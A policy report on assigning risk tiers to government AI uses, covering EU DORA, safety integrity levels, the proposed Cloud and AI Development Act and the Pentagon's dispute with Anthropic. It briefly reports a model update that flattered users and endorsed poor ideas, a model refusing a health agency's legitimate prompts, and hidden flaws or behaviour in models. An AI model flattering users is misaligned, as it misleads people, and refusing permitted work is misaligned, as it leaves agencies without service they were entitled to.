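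The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health care, emergency services, financial services, and government services and facilities. A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, retained them. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a list of 55 "national critical functions", such as conducting elections, supplying water and providing medical care. These are functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. An executive order of March 2025 called for a review of critical infrastructure policy, including NSM-22, and for proposals to change how the government organises such functions.

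Functions are closer than sectors to the uses that AI rules classify. An election, for example, depends on county offices, software companies and the postal service, which belong to different sectors. The definition also covers corruption and dysfunction, so it includes a service that keeps running but gives wrong results. But some functions are so broad that an agency would still need to assess each use of AI within them. "Operate government" could include both paying benefits and drafting press releases.

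### DORA: designating critical suppliers

Even a bank that follows every security rule may have to stop operating if its cloud provider fails. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore lets financial regulators designate certain technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes a three-step process for designating critical technology suppliers to financial firms. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, and its counterparts for banking and insurance first collect the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They then assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Finally, they notify the suppliers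 they consider critical, and those suppliers can respond before the decision becomes final.

Once regulators have designated a supplier as critical, they can inspect it, request information and make recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) lists incident reporting, subcontracting and security among the procedures regulators assess. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that they must also consider their dependence on AI developers whose models they use through another company's software.

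Regulators have not yet designated any specialist AI developer. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 suppliers, including SAP, Bloomberg and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The three cloud businesses also sell access to AI models, so some of the AI that banks use comes from designated companies.

That may change, as officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that regulators signalled an extension to specialist AI companies. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but regulators have set no timetable.

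The United Kingdom has a similar scheme and has not designated a specialist AI developer either. Its first four "critical third parties" were Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). UK regulators oversee only the systemic services that these companies provide to finance, so designating a cloud company does not necessarily bring its AI models under supervision.

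DORA's most useful idea for government AI is probably the test of how easily a customer could replace a supplier. The AI rules described earlier do not use this test to set a tier. If two agencies used AI for the same job, an outage would be much more serious for one that had built its whole case system around a single provider than for one that could switch models in an afternoon. DORA covers only finance, however, so regulators would not designate an AI company under it just because many benefits agencies depended on that company.

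### Safety integrity levels: a tier as a failure rate

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants use more exact tiers. Under the international standard IEC 61508, each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates.

The ranges below are for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The last column shows how many consecutive failure-free trials would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the upper limit for that level.

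| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The trial counts come from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

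*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. An agency that tests its AI on 500 cases and finds no errors can claim only that the error rate is below about 1 in 170.

Engineers do not usually have to run all these trials. For hardware, they can calculate a failure rate from data on the components. For software, IEC 61508 sets out methods of specification, design and checking that become stricter at each higher level. These methods are hard to apply to a large language model, because developers train it on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. An agency therefore has to rely much more on trials.

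The trials also take a lot of staff time. If a caseworker needs half an hour to check the AI's answer on a disability claim, checking 30,000 claims would take 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The test claims must resemble those the system will handle in practice. If only three of the 30,000 claimants have a certain rare illness, the agency learns almost nothing about how the AI handles claims from people with that illness. Last year's claims may not represent next year's, especially after a change in the law, and an attacker can look for inputs that make the system fail. If the provider updates the model, the agency can no longer be sure that the earlier results apply.

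Even a successful test might not be enough. An agency that decides a million claims a year with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still make 100 wrong decisions.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. A waterworks might let AI choose the chlorine dose while a simple, separate device blocks any dose above a safe maximum. Engineers can then demonstrate that device's failure rate, and they need much less proof about the AI. This works because the device can check the dose against a number. No such number can identify a wrongly refused disability claim, so benefits agencies have to rely on other safeguards, such as review by a caseworker.

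### Where sectors give the wrong answer

An organisation in a critical sector also does many trivial things. A power company might use AI to write its staff newsletter, and a hospital might use it to plan canteen menus. If every use took the tier of its sector, both would needlessly require strong protection. NIS2 partly avoids this by requiring security measures to be proportionate to the risk. The EU AI Act's infrastructure category is narrower still, covering AI only when it is a safety component in running services such as road traffic, water or electricity.

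It is more dangerous to assume that a use of AI is not critical because NIS2 does not cover the body using it. The directive excludes courts and covers local governments only if their country chooses to include them. A court might use AI to move urgent requests for protection from a violent partner to the front of the queue. If the system failed on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday, someone could be attacked while their request waited. A small council could also depend on AI to decide when to send flood warnings.

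Sector lists can still help identify services that deserve a closer look, but they should not determine the tier. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go beyond sector lists by having member states assess "sub-sectors and use cases" when they decide how much protection from foreign control is necessary.

To judge how serious an interruption would be, an agency could compare how soon people would be harmed with how long the fallback would take to start. Emergency call handlers may have only minutes, while diplomats could probably manage for weeks without an AI index of their cables. If a court would need two days to arrange a manual search of its requests, but an applicant could be in danger within hours, the use is critical even though the court is not in a critical sector. The use would be much less critical if a duty clerk could read the requests the same evening.

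## Which uses require a government to control the AI itself?

Some government uses of AI need independent control as well as a fallback. If an AI system that sorts a court's urgent requests stops working, a duty clerk can take over. But the clerk can do little if the company running the system reads the requests, or if a foreign state orders the company to hand them over. The European Commission tries to identify such uses in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026, which links the protection a public body must buy to the importance of the activity.

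The Commission wants to fill a gap in the AI Act. It told the European Parliament and the Council that the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". By sovereignty it means roughly what this report calls independent control.

The proposal is not yet law; the European Parliament's research service listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. The details below could change before the Parliament and national governments agree on a final version.

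### The four Union assurance levels

The European Commission's proposed *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, the rented computing on which much government AI runs. The levels do not apply to AI models. To reach a given level, a service must also meet all the criteria for the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
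|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign-controlled provider** | Allowed, if established in the EU | Allowed, with proof that whoever controls it cannot read data or disrupt the service | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved its home country | Excluded |
| **Staff** | Support can come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Work in the EU | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate for classified information | At least as strict as level 3 |
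| **Software** | No known duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign state | Full list of components, blocks on remote tampering, and a plan for replacing foreign software | At least as strict as level 2 | Provider controls every component, and no foreign party controls its development |
| **Security** | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" EU certificate | "Substantial" EU certificate | "High" EU certificate |
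| **Who checks** | The provider, whose evidence a national authority normally reviews | Independent auditor, every year | Independent auditor, every year | Independent auditor, every year |

At the first three levels, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly asks otherwise. At level 4, sensitive data must stay exclusively in the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The security certificates depend on an EU scheme for cloud services that does not exist yet, so national certificates would be used at levels 2 and 3 until it does.

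The requirements tighten most between level 2 and level 3. At level 2, an American company's European subsidiary can qualify if it shows that its parent cannot read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the subsidiary enforce American sanctions. At level 3, the subsidiary normally cannot qualify, whatever safeguards it has, because an American company controls it.

Level 3 has an exception for "associated" countries, which the Commission could approve one by one. Such a country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It could not have the power to make the provider disrupt its service or hand over data in conflict with EU law, and it would have to open its own cloud market and public contracts to European companies. The United States would struggle to qualify because of the Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies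 even when the data is stored abroad. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that this law makes level 3 difficult for American companies to reach. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that level 4 has no such exception.

### Which activities need which level

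Under Article 29, each member state would have to assess its public sector's use of cloud services within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that. The EU's own institutions would have to do the same. The assessment has two steps.

The first step is to identify activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order". These can be in any sector that NIS2 covers, or in national security, internal security, border management, defence, justice or law enforcement. The proposal could therefore cover courts, which NIS2 excludes.

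The second step is to assign each of these activities to level 2, 3 or 4. The assessors must consider at least:

- how sensitive and critical the data are, how much there is, and what could happen to the people it describes;
- how likely it is that a foreign state or company would gain unlawful access, and how that would affect public order;
- how likely the service is to be disrupted, and how that would affect public order.

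The Commission would publish a method for these assessments and review the results. If it found a country's choice of level inadequate, it could set the level itself.

Article 30 turns the results into a purchasing rule. Public bodies could buy only services at levels 2 to 4 for activities that contribute to public order, and would use level 1 for everything else. The foreign ministry that indexes confidential cables would probably need level 3 or 4, and the press office that drafts announcements would need level 1. The rule covers cloud services that a public body buys for its exclusive use, so it would not apply to a ministry that ran its AI on its own servers.

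A public body could depart from the rule in exceptional cases, with a justification, if:

- no recognised service can do the job, there is no reasonable alternative, and the body did not create the problem by writing its requirements too narrowly;
- it ran a similar tender within the past year and received no suitable bids or bidders;
- following the rule would be disproportionately expensive.

The first exception could matter a great deal for AI. If the most accurate model for reading medical files were available only on an American company's cloud, a benefits agency might argue that nothing else could do the job. Its success would depend on whether "the job" meant reading the files or reading them as accurately as that model. Article 30 also does not require a body that uses an exception to choose the next-best level, so a police force that could not afford a level 3 service might choose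 one with no recognition at all.

If an assessment shows that an activity needs a different service, the public body must move within a reasonable time, no later than 12 months. That may be enough time to move stored files, but it is a much tighter limit for an AI system. A new cloud may not offer the same model, and the public body would then have to repeat its tests, adjust the software around the model and retrain its caseworkers. Article 29 requires governments to consider technical feasibility and continuity when they plan a move, but does not allow them to extend the limit.

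Mondaq reports that the Commission's working assumption is that about 1% of workloads would need level 4, the highest. Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and the legal scholar Kristina Irion put about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. If the two estimates are comparable, a little under 30% would be left for levels 2 and 3. The real shares would depend on how governments interpret "public order".

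### One level for several needs

An emergency call centre and a foreign ministry might both fall under level 3 for different reasons. The call centre cannot tolerate an outage of more than a few minutes, while the ministry mainly fears that someone will read its cables. Each would have to buy the whole set of level 3 protections, just as a US agency with one high rating under FIPS 199 starts from the full set of "high" security controls.

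The European Commission already had a more flexible method in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), under which a buyer sets a minimum level for each of several objectives and rejects any bid that misses one. According to heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, there are eight objectives, including control over where data is kept, protection from foreign legal demands, and independence for key technology. A foreign ministry could set a high minimum for protection from foreign legal demands and lower minimums for the other objectives.

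The framework also produces an overall score for comparing bids. The Commission used both this score and the separate minimums in a €180 million cloud contract, and had to publish a clarification after questions about how it had applied them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*, the overall score rests on 48 criteria. As with the Canadian questionnaire, a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another, but the separate minimums limit this problem. For AI, separate minimums would fit the differences between uses better than four fixed levels, although fixed levels are simpler for buyers and easier to recognise across 27 countries.

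### Objections to the proposal

Warso and Irion object mainly to the public-order test. Because it comes first, governments would never apply the three risk factors to the roughly 70% of activities that fail it. For example, the files used to rank disability claims hold medical and financial records, but a government could decide that paying benefits has little to do with public order, a term the proposal does not define. The benefits agency would then use a level 1 service, which no independent auditor has to check. It might not be allowed to buy a higher-level service, because under Article 30 such bodies "shall use" level 1 services. The Commission describes level 1 as a minimum in its summary, but Warso and Irion warn that the framework could end up setting a maximum.

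The Commission argues in the proposal that most public services do not need the highest levels, which is clearly right for press releases and canteen menus. There may also be a legal reason for the test. The EU has promised other members of the World Trade Organization access to many of its public contracts, and the Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. If it dropped the test, as Warso and Irion would prefer, the restrictions might be harder to defend. Their second choice, a broad definition of public order, looks more practical. For example, a definition that covered large collections of health records would bring the disability claims into the assessment and keep the link to trade law.

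They also object that level 2 leaves room for the "sovereign cloud" arrangements of large American companies, in which a European subsidiary or partner offers a specially protected version of the service. The Commission itself writes in the proposal that the tailored versions now on sale do not solve the problems of foreign law and possible disruption. Level 2 would require providers to prove that they had solved them, so a lot would depend on how strict the auditors were. Some might fail any subsidiary whose parent must obey American orders, while others might accept a contract and a separate data centre. Encryption would help protect stored files, but a model usually has to work on readable text, which is harder to hide from whoever runs the machines.

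American companies and their allies make the opposite complaint. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement for the technology industry association CCIA, Peters (2026) calls the proposal discriminatory and says it risks fragmenting the market. The proposal does treat companies differently according to who controls them, and Mondaq describes level 4 as designed to be effectively unavailable to American-controlled providers. But the difference is limited, because foreign-controlled companies could still compete at levels 1 and 2, which would probably cover most public work. The charge of fragmentation is weaker, because some EU countries are already writing their own rules for sovereign clouds, and a single set of levels would replace them.

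The Commission argues for treating foreign providers differently because Europe has become so dependent on them. Three non-European companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. These figures show that it would be serious if foreign providers withdrew their services, but they don't show that this is likely.

Others worry about cost and quality. The law firm CMS argues in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* that the rules should strengthen security without weakening innovation, competition or global integration. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, supports common criteria but wants them to be proportionate. The Commission expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset the costs to public authorities, which seems optimistic for an agency that has to move a working service within a year.

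A loss of quality may matter more for AI than for file storage. If a benefits agency had to switch to a model that misread twice as many medical reports, it would be protected against a foreign order that may never come, but claimants would receive more wrong decisions every week. The exceptions in Article 30 offer some relief, but they mention missing services and high prices, not lower accuracy.

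Eurosmart (2026), a digital security industry group, thinks the proposal is too weak and wants organisations in NIS2's sectors of high criticality to use level 3 or 4 services. Applied literally, this would require a power company to use a cloud fit for classified documents even for routine work such as writing a staff newsletter. The Commission's plan to assess activities is better, provided that governments assess all the important ones.

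Warso and Irion also object to the Commission's role. It would decide which countries count as associated and could overrule national assessments, so a trading partner that wanted better access for its companies could press the Commission for it. They recommend that an independent board of national authorities keep national decisions consistent, and that there be a public consultation before the EU approves any country.

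### What the levels leave out when the service is AI

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) uses "AI computing services" to mean computing resources for running AI systems. An agency could therefore rent level 3 servers from a European company and install a model trained in the United States or China. The servers would meet the criteria, which would not cover the agency's choice of model.

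It is less clear how the criteria apply when the cloud company supplies the model as part of its service. They cover software and exclude hardware, but a trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, and the proposal does not specify whether those numbers count as software. At level 4, the answer could determine which AI a defence ministry may use. If a model is a software component, no foreign party may control its development, which would rule out every American and Chinese model offered through the service. If it is not, European governments could do their most sensitive work with a model whose training no European controlled or saw.

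Even at level 2, the software criteria would be hard to apply to a model because they call for source code audits of security-relevant foreign components. An auditor can read code line by line and find a command that sends data abroad, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way.

Another part of the proposal does mention AI systems directly. It would require public bodies to give some credit for European technology when they buy innovative cloud services or AI. The Commission suggests no more than 15 points out of 120, and the credit may not decide the contract. This might help a European AI company win a close contest, but it would not give the government control over the model it bought.

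### The layers of independent control

For AI, it helps to divide independent control into five layers, because a government can have one without the others.

| Layer | What control of it protects | What the EU levels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | The confidentiality of files, questions and answers | Some uses of customer data to train AI |
| **Computing** | The ability to keep the service running | Who makes the chips and servers |
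| **Model** | The ability to keep, test and adapt the same AI | Who trained it and who holds a copy |
| **Updates** | Protection from remote changes or shutdown | How to treat a change to the model itself |
| **Staff** | The ability to operate and repair the system | Skills within the public body |

Control of data depends on law as well as location. A server in Frankfurt keeps a claimant's medical file in Germany, but if an American company can open the file, an American court may be able to order it to do so. A provider might also train AI on the data. From level 2 upwards, the criteria bar foreign-run AI systems from training on data generated by using the service. Warso and Irion point out that this does not clearly protect all the data a customer puts into the service, and does not expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on that data within the EU. They want to require the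 public body's explicit permission in every case.

Controlling its own computing protects a government if a provider or foreign state withdraws the service. This control is never complete, because few countries can make the advanced chips that large models need. But losing access to new chips is less urgent than losing a cloud service, because machines the government already owns will normally keep working for years, which leaves time to find another supplier. Warso and Irion still think it is a mistake to leave hardware out of the criteria, because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected.

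An agency that holds its own copy of a model can keep using the version it has tested. If it only sends questions to a provider's model, the provider can replace or retire that model. A benefits department might find that its system began ranking claims for mental illness lower over a weekend, though the department changed nothing. An agency with its own copy can also train it further, for example on the wording of national benefit law.

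Accepting software updates and refusing them can both be dangerous. A supplier that can repair software remotely can often also change or disable it, and Virkkunen told reporters that nobody should be able to activate a "kill switch". But an agency that blocks all updates will leave known security holes open. A sensible arrangement is for the agency to receive updates as files, test them on a separate machine, and install them only when it decides to. When an update changes the model, the agency should also repeat at least some of its accuracy tests.

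A government that owns the servers and a copy of the model has very little independent control in practice if it employs nobody who can run them. Level 3 requires the people who provide the service to be EU citizens, which makes it harder for a foreign state to pressure them. It does not ensure that anyone in the ministry could take over if the provider went bankrupt.

The layers a government needs to control depend on the use. For the confidential cables, data and staff matter most, because an outage is only a nuisance. An emergency call centre depends most on computing and on engineers who can restore the service at night. For the ranking of claims, the model and its updates matter at least as much as where the files are stored, because an unannounced change could harm thousands of people without interrupting the service. How soon a loss of control becomes intolerable also depends on how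 the provider might fail, for example through a contract dispute or a government order.

### What open weights provide

The most direct way for a government to control a model is to use one with open weights. The developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that a ministry has stored. The ministry decides when to change versions, can test the same version as often as it likes, and does not have to send its questions to the developer.

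These benefits are smaller if the ministry runs the downloaded model on a rented cloud. The ministry then controls the model but not the servers, so the cloud company may still be able to read the data or stop the service. The ministry could solve this problem by running the model on its own servers, but it would have to pay for the machines and staff.

A developer that publishes a model's weights may not publish the training data or method, so the agency may be unable to rebuild the model or find out why it makes a certain mistake. The weights can also contain flaws that ordinary tests miss. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the agency's model will still work but will slowly fall behind newer models.

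Open weights also reduce some of the risks of depending on a foreign developer. If an American government contractor runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, the developer cannot switch it off, and the parameters alone cannot send data to China. Two of the main reasons for wanting independent control are therefore much weaker than they would be for a Chinese cloud service. However, the model could still have hidden flaws, and the contractor would still rely on the developer for better versions.

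If a government banned such models from all its contract work, it would treat a contractor that uses one to draft newsletters the same as a contractor that uses one to find weaknesses in a power grid. Banning the models only where steered or faulty output could do serious harm would be more consistent with a system of tiers.

A government can still become dependent on a model with open weights. An agency that has adapted a model, written software around it and trained staff in how it behaves cannot easily replace it, even though it has its own copy. A government that wants to be able to switch to another model would need to test a second one on the same work before it depends on the first.

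## How should the ways a provider can fail affect the tier?

A provider can fail in at least seven ways, and they call for different remedies. An agency that has tested a second model can switch to it when its first provider's service stops, but the switch will fail if both models run on the same cloud and that cloud is down. Switching also will not undo the theft of files that hackers have copied.

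The table compares five remedies. A fixed version is one the provider agrees not to change, and a self-hosted model is a copy the agency runs on its own machines.

| Failure | Second provider | Fixed version | Self-hosted model | Contract terms | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outage** | Helps, unless both share a cloud | No help | Helps if the agency's machines are reliable | Compensation only | Helps |
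| **Changed or retired model** | Helps after new tests | Helps until retirement | Helps | Can secure notice | Helps |
| **Refusal of a use** | Helps if its terms differ | No help | Helps if the licence allows the use | Help if settled beforehand | Helps |
| **Exclusion by the government itself** | Helps | No help | No help | Little help | Helps |
| **Foreign order or sanctions** | Helps if outside that state's reach | No help | Helps | Little help | Helps |
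| **Security breach** | Cannot recover data | Little help | Depends on the agency's own security | Can secure logs and warnings | Lets the agency disconnect |
| **Insolvency** | Helps | No help | Helps | Can secure a handover | Helps |

### Outages

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. Amazon traced it to an automated system that had left the address record for one of its databases empty. Banks, the UK tax authority's website and the AI search company Perplexity all had problems. Keeping the AI model at a fixed version would not have helped Perplexity's customers, and contracts usually entitle customers only to money back after an outage.

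A second provider is the obvious remedy, but its value depends on what the two providers share. Suppose a service is available 99.5% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the service is down for about 44 of them. If a second provider is equally reliable and fully independent, the chance that both are down at once is:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

That is about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose both providers run on the same cloud, which is down 0.2% of the time. Those failures are part of each provider's 0.5%, so each also fails for its own reasons about 0.3% of the time. The agency has no service when the cloud is down, or when the cloud is up and both providers fail separately:

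0.002 + (0.998 × 0.003 × 0.003) ≈ 0.00201

That is about 17.6 hours a year, roughly 80 times the figure for independent providers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cloud, and adding a third provider on the same cloud would save less than five minutes a year. An agency should therefore ask both providers which cloud, region and login system they use before it counts one as a backup for the other.

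Even 13 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes an instant switch. If the first provider fails ten times a year and staff need half an hour to switch each time, the agency loses five hours of service a year. Averages also don't show how the downtime is spread. Forty-four hours could mean more than 500 five-minute interruptions, which a benefits office would barely notice but an emergency call centre could not accept.

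An agency that runs the model on its own servers does not depend on the provider's cloud, but a small ministry's servers may well be less reliable than Amazon's. Staff can continue working manually through any of these failures if they can still open the case files. If those files are on the same cloud as the AI, an outage of that cloud will stop manual work too.

### Changed and retired models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but its tests had not stopped the release. A similar change to a model used in a benefits office might make it agree with whatever a caseworker suspected about a claimant.

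A fixed model version prevents this kind of surprise until the provider retires it. The agency must then test the replacement. With six months' notice, it would need about 18 people working full-time to check 30,000 claims. Most agencies would settle for a smaller test, and so would know less about the new model. A contract can secure longer notice.

A second provider helps less here than in an outage, because its model will make different mistakes and needs its own tests. Only a self-hosted copy lets the agency decide when to change models.

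### Refusal of a use

A provider's contract may forbid a use, or the model may refuse to do the work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mild case of refusal. In 2025 Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

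An agency can find such refusals by testing a model on its real questions before launch. If the model's weights are open, the agency can also train the refusals out of its own copy, though this may also remove useful safeguards.

A provider's contract can forbid a use even though the model may be able to do the work. A self-hosted copy does not help if its licence contains the same ban. The agency has to agree on the permitted uses before it signs, or keep a second provider whose terms allow the uses it needs. Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on permitted uses in 2026, and the Pentagon then excluded the company.

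### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions made for national security work. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used the model.

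In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

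On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, thought the two threats were inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Hegseth's position has some merit, though, because a government is most exposed to a supplier it cannot do without.

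Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that needed to phase it out, such as the Department, six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Within days the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days.

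Some civilian agencies acted much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, the department would have done this before it started using Claude. One contractor for the US Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model.

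Self-hosting does not protect an agency from losing a model when its own leadership orders the model removed. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Department's systems. The Department still had to remove Claude because its leadership ordered it.

### The California ruling

The Department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees to keep using Claude, AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the designation under the other law, so contractors still could not use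 Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the law concerns covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

She also found the government's evidence thin. The Department had made its case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which the Department had linked in its memo to the company's statements in the press.

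The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not properly considered milder measures. The Department was still free to choose another supplier.

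Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. The 2018 law in this case has a broader definition. The majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

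Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can be labeled a supply chain risk without a bad motive. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Judge Lin in California had found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and noted that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

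Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Department will need new versions of Claude and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". It added that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

Katsas reached the opposite conclusion from Lin on free speech. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he observed that Anthropic had long campaigned for limits on AI while the Department gave it more work. The Department acted only after the contract talks broke down. The dates alone cannot settle the point, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal of the contract term and a public criticism of the government's position.

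Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and would have limited the law to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Department finds unreasonable. Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though CCIA, a trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

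The two rulings are easier to reconcile on what the laws mean than on free speech. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Both rulings could still change. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal the California decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree.

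### What each side's argument implies for tiers

For a use that must work within minutes, the tier should require the agency to get the permitted uses in writing before launch or choose another provider. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Whichever account is correct, waiting an hour for a provider to approve an exception would be a loss of service for such a use.

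The "trapped in amber" argument also has force. A fixed version protects an agency for a while, but most agencies will eventually want a better model, and the provider decides how to train it. However, this is true of every provider. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, but that description fits all large language models. Her point supports testing each new version from any company, as the Department and its cloud suppliers already did with Claude, but it does not by itself support a stricter tier for one company. How much such tests can reveal about hidden behaviour is a separate problem, which also arises with misaligned AI.

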